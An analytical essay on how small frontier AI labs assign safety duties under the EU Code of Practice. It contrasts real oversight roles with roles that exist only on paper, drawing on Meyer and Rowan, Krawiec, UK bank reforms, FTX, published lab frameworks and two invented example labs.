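Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They recommend the lowest level, which reflects the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second for the leading companies. They consider the top two infeasible for now. So even with good access, an outside evaluator in 2026 can tell a board a great deal about a model but can't guarantee that nobody misled the evaluator.

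### What a lab can't buy

Assurance is the easiest duty to buy because an assurer gives a judgement and leaves the decision to others, so an outsider needs access and honesty but no power over the lab's staff. The Code lists external assurance providers among those who can hold duties. The lab mainly has to choose a supplier, give it access and read its report.

A lab can buy part of its support and monitoring from contractors, who can design tests, rerun them or watch the logs for signs of misuse. They can strengthen a safety lead's work but can't easily replace her. The Code's easier terms still expect an executive to be responsible for monitoring, and a contractor who visits for six weeks won't be there when someone moves the release date or cuts the testers' computing time.

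Risk ownership has to stay with the people who can change the risk. The Head of Research owns it because she can retrain the model, strengthen the filter or postpone the launch. A consultant can't do any of these things unless the lab hands over control of its research, which would make the consultant the Head of Research in practice. Legal responsibility also stays with the lab, including the duty to report serious incidents.

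Oversight depends on what the overseer can do when management disagrees. Companies pay outside directors, but those directors can demand documents, refuse to approve a release and, in many companies, dismiss the chief executive. A firm whose contract the chief executive can end with a month's notice can only advise. The Code allows oversight by an independent council, and a paid council could oversee a lab if its members could stop a release and management couldn't remove them. The lab would have to write both conditions into its own rules, because no supplier can provide them.

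The lab also needs someone who understands the assurance it has bought. Suppose an outside evaluator reports four days before launch that the model exceeds the danger threshold when web search is on. The Head of Research has to decide whether to postpone the launch, and the director has to know enough to object if she doesn't.

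## Structures that exist only on paper

A paper structure is a governance arrangement that appears in a company's documents but doesn't affect its decisions. A lab may have a safety lead, a board committee and a hired auditor and still have only a paper structure, if it releases every model on the date the chief executive first chose. An evaluator may warn of a problem four days before launch, but the warning is useful only if somebody at the lab can act on it.

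Young companies have other imperfect arrangements that outsiders can mistake for paper structures.

| Arrangement | In the documents? | Effect on decisions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | Barely | Real, but dependent on particular people | Write it down |
| New | Yes | Unknown, because no hard decision has come up yet | Rehearse one |
| Understaffed | Yes | Real, but some problems get past | More people or fewer releases |
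| Paper | Yes | None | Give the role some power, or take it off the chart |

If a head of research always shows her test results to one sceptical colleague, who has twice changed her mind about a release, the lab has an informal check that works, at least until the colleague leaves. A safety lead's role probably exists only on paper if she signs off five releases and none of them changes. If she has time to review only two of the five but improves both, she is understaffed.

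A role can also carry real authority over small decisions but only nominal authority over large ones. A safety lead may be able to get a filter repaired whenever she asks, yet have no chance of changing a launch date.

### Why companies adopt structures they don't use

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and policies because other people expect them to. A new company can adopt these ready-made, since professional bodies have defined what a risk officer does and consultants can supply the policy. Investors or regulators will ask to see both. Having them makes the company look responsible, which helps it attract money and survive whether or not the work improves.

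A review procedure designed for any company may fit a training run badly, and following it exactly would slow everyone down. If the company rejected the procedure, it would lose the respectability that came with it. Meyer and Rowan argue that many organisations instead practise "decoupling", keeping the procedure but loosening its connection to the work. Managers inspect less, goals become vague, and staff settle practical matters among themselves. Companies in the same industry can therefore work very differently even when their organisation charts are similar.

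Decoupling is most likely where outsiders can't easily judge the results. Meyer and Rowan point out that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. AI labs are unusual because only part of their work is hard to judge. A lab soon learns whether its training methods work because anyone can compare benchmark scores, but hardly anyone can tell whether its safety work prevented a disaster. A lab's safety roles are therefore more likely than its research roles to differ from what people actually do. One warning sign would be a board report that gives the number of tests but not the problems they found.

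None of this requires dishonesty, and staff who believe in a structure may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall. They rely on examples and earlier research, and leave others to test their hypotheses.

The law can give companies a second motive to create structures that exist only on paper. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) examines American rules that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme, and finds little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct. Courts and regulators struggle to judge whether a programme works, particularly after something has gone wrong, and a company can easily copy the outward signs of a good one. A company that profits from breaking the law can then continue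 to do so and face smaller penalties.

Honest companies lose too, because they add expensive procedures for fear of having fewer than their competitors. Krawiec thinks most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. She criticizes the legal system for rewarding companies so generously for having procedures on paper.

The Code offers a similar reward, since a signatory that allocates duties on the Code's terms can presume that it has met Measure 8.1. The AI Office can read the allocation in a few minutes, but it might need weeks to find out whether the people assigned to monitor risk are doing so. This supports giving smaller companies easier terms, as the Code does, because if it pressed every sixty-person lab to fill five separate roles, some labs would fill them in name only.

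### British banks and FTX

According to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013), some of the elaborate controls at UK banks before the financial crisis were "Potemkin villages", which gave the appearance of control and oversight without the reality. Many banks had adopted the three lines model with active encouragement from regulators, and it seemed to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Much of it had become a box-ticking exercise in which staff followed the process without using judgement.

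The commission was just as critical of the regulators' own system, which approved senior bankers individually but in practice gave nobody meaningful responsibility. When things went wrong, executives pleaded ignorance or used what the commission called "the Murder on the Orient Express defence", arguing that everyone had been party to the decision.

It recommended that banks record in writing which senior person holds each key responsibility, and that this person remain responsible even after delegating the work. It also recommended giving the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit direct access to the board and much stronger protection for their independence.

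The commission based these conclusions on testimony and documents, and did not compare banks that used the three lines model with banks that didn't. It also focused mostly on very large banks, where a duty could get lost among thousands of people. At a sixty-person lab, everybody knows who makes the decisions, so the greater danger is that nobody can contradict that person.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with a few hundred employees, went bankrupt in November 2022. John Ray, who took over as chief executive to manage the bankruptcy, told the court he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls (Fortune, 2022). A very small group of people had controlled FTX, and many of its companies had never held a board meeting.

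A later report by Ray's team, quoted in Blockworks' *8 New Findings About FTX From Exchange's New Management*, found that FTX "lacked any internal audit function whatsoever" and that board oversight was "effectively non-existent". The founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and two colleagues controlled nearly every significant part of the business, although none had much experience managing risk. Bankman-Fried ignored advice to improve the controls. Daniel (2023), summarising the same report, describes a culture of cracking down on anyone who flagged a potential problem.

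FTX is an unusual example of a paper structure because it had few roles even on its organization chart. The fiction was mainly in what its leaders told outsiders. finews.asia's *FTX Debtors Release First Report* says they falsely claimed to manage the group responsibly while showing little interest in oversight. FTX told customers that its software would automatically close a trader's losing positions before the losses could spread. It had secretly exempted Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, even though Alameda was the one customer that could sink the exchange. An AI lab would have the same problem if its release rules applied to every model except its flagship.

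FTX is a relevant parallel for a lab with a weak safety role because three people could run almost everything there and nobody else had the standing to stop them. The parallel does not extend to the fraud for which a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023.

### What small labs have published

Outsiders can usually see only a small lab's few documents. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral and Inflection AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to assign roles, responsibilities and resources for carrying them out. A few more companies joined later, among them Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models.

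Magic published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024, when it had about two dozen employees. Under the policy, engineers test the company's models on coding benchmarks. If a model scores above 50% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, Magic must test it for dangerous capabilities. If those tests aren't ready, Magic must stop developing the model until they are. A designated employee reports to the board every quarter on how far the company has carried out the policy.

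That is a lot for a company of two dozen people, and the 50% trigger is specific enough for an outsider to check. The policy gives the board a role but doesn't name the employee who reports to it. The engineers who build the model also run the first tests on it. The public can't tell whether the quarterly reports ever reached the board.

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Magic was almost certainly the smallest, and Mistral was not included. In October 2024, SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies, put Mistral's risk management in its lowest category. Both facts are weak evidence of how Mistral works now. As a signatory of the Code, Mistral has to tell the AI Office who holds each responsibility, but the public may see only a summary.

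Other labs' silence has simpler explanations. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before the Seoul summit, and Inflection then stopped competing to build frontier models. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing, so it has had no release decision to explain.

Independent ratings don't fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index graded eight companies, including only one of the six developers compared earlier, DeepSeek, which got a D. The index relies heavily on published documents and companies' survey answers, so a lab with a good private check would score badly and could rank below one whose structure is only well described on paper.

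Thinking Machines Lab has published more about a release than most labs of its size. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives 41 billion active parameters, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, puts the training data at 45 trillion tokens. The rough formula for training compute then gives:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

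That is just above the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The estimate is too rough to be conclusive, but a company that probably has fewer than 250 employees may well have passed that threshold.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's release decision. Its staff ran their own safety tests, and four outside organisations tested the model for different kinds of harm. Researchers also retrained a version to comply with harmful requests, to estimate what a criminal could get from it. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already pose.

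This was serious testing for a young lab. But the conclusion is attributed only to "we", and neither the post nor the model card identifies who owned the risk, who checked that person's conclusion, or whether the board had a say. Willison found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

This doesn't mean nobody checked. Several of the card's headings resemble those of the documentation form in the Code's transparency chapter, and that form has no question about who approved a release. Thinking Machines also calls its post a high-level framework and plans a more detailed one, with criteria for access and conditions for stopping. Meyer and Rowan list promises of reform among the ways an organisation can handle a gap between its structure and its work, but an honest new company would make the same promise. A more useful test is whether Thinking Machines publishes the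 stopping conditions before it releases its next, more capable model.

### When the one person leaves

Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left two weeks after the company released Inkling. She cited her health and workload, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining it, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. At OpenAI she had been vice-president of research with a focus on safety, according to Contrary Research. Press accounts don't describe her as head of safety at Thinking Machines, so her departure may not have left that role empty. But if she had been the lab's only risk monitor, it would have lost her just as outside users were starting to find the model's faults.

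She was at least the fourth of six co-founders to leave. The Next Web reports that 13 of the 42 founding members had left by May. The chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, had left in January, when chief executive Mira Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with him (Drew, *Thinking Machines' Personnel Shake-Up*).

That change came with very little notice. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, cite a memo by OpenAI executive Fidji Simo. By her account, Zoph told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and he was out by Wednesday. Two other members of the founding team went to OpenAI with him.

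Even rich small labs struggle to prevent such losses. Kahn and Goldman explain that young labs can't match the cash that established companies offer, and that their shares look riskier and take longer to turn into money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that AI companies recruit from the same small pool of researchers, and that even enormous pay and prestigious titles often fail to keep them. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) mentions an earlier suggestion that investors impose tighter retention terms on founders. Such terms might help keep founders, but they probably wouldn't cover a safety lead who joined later.

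The founding team's losses give a rough idea of how often a role held by one person might fall empty. Thinking Machines announced itself in February 2025, so it lost 31% of its founding members in about fifteen months, or roughly 26% a year. At a steady rate, that means an average stay of about 40 months. If the lab needs six months to replace its monitor, then:

share of time the post is empty = 6 ÷ (40 + 6) ≈ 13%

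The post would be empty for nearly seven weeks a year. With a trained deputy who leaves at the same rate, both posts would be empty at once less than 2% of the time if the two departures were unrelated. The January departures suggest that they often aren't. However, rivals probably pursue star researchers harder than safety leads, so the 26% departure rate may be too high.

When the safety lead's post is vacant, the organisation chart rarely shows it. The head of research most likely becomes acting safety lead because she already knows the tests. She then holds both roles, though nobody decided to combine them. Something similar happened at Safe Superintelligence in 2025, when its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta and its leading scientist, Ilya Sutskever, took over his job as well. Under the two-person arrangement that the Code's easier terms seem to allow, one resignation would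 remove both the risk owner and the monitor.

A lab can guard against this with little effort or expense. Its Framework could name a deputy for each duty, have the outside director fill any vacancy, and bar the release of a more capable model while the monitor's post is empty. The monitor should keep her test plans and unresolved objections where the deputy can read them, because a successor without them will depend on the head of research to explain what went wrong last time.

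### How to tell whether a role is real

Gomez and colleagues distinguish structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, from operational information, such as staff interviews and incident records. They treat procedures and technical data, such as logs, as separate categories. A structure that exists only on paper produces plenty of structural information but few traces in interviews and logs, so a director or regulator should look there.

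An obvious test of the monitor's role is whether the monitor has ever delayed a release, but this test works slowly. Suppose a director thinks the role is equally likely to be real or nominal, and that a real monitor would delay three releases in ten and a nominal one none. After one release without a delay, the chance that the role is nominal rises from 50% to 59%. After six, it reaches 89%, but that would take six years at a lab that releases one model a year.

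A good monitor may settle her objections weeks before the launch, so that formal delays are rare. If a real monitor would delay only one release in twenty, six punctual launches raise the chance that the role is nominal to only 58%. The director should therefore also compare the first release plan with the final one to see whether the monitor changed the safeguards, features or tests.

Who can dismiss the monitor is easier to check, because it is written in her contract and the company's rules. If the head of research can dismiss her, cut her bonus or abolish her post, her objections depend on the goodwill of the person she is objecting to. Requiring the outside director's consent to a dismissal costs nothing, but it protects her only if the director is willing to refuse, which may be hard to tell until someone tries to dismiss her.

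What the monitor could find depends on how much computing power she controls, when she first gets the model, and whether she can use a version without its safeguards. Computing logs record most of this, and staff can't easily rewrite them afterwards. A monitor who gets the model three days before launch, through the same interface as customers, could run only basic tests.

The most informative check is probably what happened to the monitor's findings. The director can pick five from the last release and see whether each led to a change, a written reason for rejecting it, or nothing. Rejection is acceptable, since monitors make mistakes too. But if every finding was only marked "noted", nobody with any power had to answer her.

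Krawiec's warning also applies to these tests. If labs learn that a regulator counts findings, some will produce trivial ones. Findings are harder to fake if they set the company back, for example by leading it to postpone a launch, leave out a feature or spend a week on expensive computing.

A new structure may have no record to examine, but the director can create one. She might arrange for an engineer to leave an important test out of a plan, then see whether the monitor notices and what happens when the monitor complains. The drill would have to use a model that the lab doesn't intend to release soon, and the drill would lose its value if the lab announced it in advance.

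### Two labs with the same chart

Alder and Birch are invented labs with eighty employees each. Each has a head of research who owns the risk, a safety lead who monitors it, an outside director who oversees both, and an audit firm that reports to the director every year. Their Frameworks describe the roles in nearly identical language because the same law firm helped draft them.

| Test | Alder | Birch |
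|---|---|---|
| Has the safety lead delayed a release? | Never | Once, by three weeks |
| Who can dismiss the safety lead? | The chief executive, with the outside director's consent | The chief executive alone |
| Budget | 4% of the lab's computing power | $2 million a year |
| First access to a new model | Six weeks before launch, with safeguards on or off | Four days before launch, as a customer would see it |
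| Findings from the last release | 31, of which 22 led to changes | 40, all marked "noted" |

Birch's training records show that a shipment of chips arrived late and the model wasn't finished by the original launch date. The chief executive postponed the launch two days before the safety lead's objection reached him. At Alder, the head of research removed the model's ability to send emails on its own after an early test went badly. She did this a month before the launch, so it never appeared as a delay. A comparison based only on delays would therefore favor Birch's safety lead.

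Birch's budget also looks generous, but the director learns from the invoices that most of it paid for a consultant's report on the lab's safety culture, which arrived after the model was on sale. Four per cent of Alder's computing power may be worth less than Birch's budget, but Alder's safety lead decides when to use it.

Of the nine findings at Alder that led to no change, six have written reasons from the head of research and three have no answer. The unanswered three all concern the next training run, which suggests that the safety lead has less influence over training than over releases. The director should ask about them before considering the wording of the Framework.

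A Framework compliance review might pass both labs. Birch promised that the safety lead would do a review before every release, and he did. The compliance reviewer would see the difference between the labs only by looking at what happened after those reviews.

### Whether a nominal role is better than none

The safety lead position at Birch may still be useful, because the next person to hold it, or a regulator, can try to enforce what is already in writing. A new safety lead who finds that the Framework gives her access to every model can demand that access as a right instead of asking for it as a favour. A researcher who reports the company to the AI Office can point to a particular promise that it broke, which is much easier than complaining that it lacks a role it never claimed to have.

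British banking offers some support for this argument. In 2016, after the commission's report, the UK introduced a scheme for named senior managers. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, about £82,000 for failing to ensure that the bank managed a supplier properly during a computer migration. The regulator could hold him to account because his responsibility was written down. However, the fine came five years after the migration locked customers out of their accounts. It also depended on the regulator's power to punish individuals, whereas the AI Act's fines apply to companies.

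Meyer and Rowan give another reason not to dismiss nominal roles. People who publicly commit themselves to a structure may feel bound to act in good faith, so a role created for appearances can become a real one. For example, a safety lead hired to satisfy investors might insist on doing the job.

When a monitor exists only on paper, other people relax. The outside director may ask fewer questions, and the head of research may test less carefully, as she did in the earlier calculation of what a second reviewer is worth. Because the monitor catches none of the extra mistakes, the lab can end up worse off than if it had left the role vacant.

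The value of a role that exists only on paper depends mostly on whether it includes powers that someone outside management can enforce. A description such as "the safety lead reviews releases" gives a later employee almost nothing to insist on. A much more useful description would specify that the safety lead receives each model thirty days before launch, that the head of research answers her findings in writing, and that the director must approve her dismissal. A court, a regulator or a determined director could check whether these commitments were kept.

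A lab that can't yet offer such terms would do better to record in its Framework that the head of research monitors her own work, and to give a date by which someone else will take over the monitoring. The outside director then knows she has to look at the tests herself, and the AI Office can ask the lab about that date.
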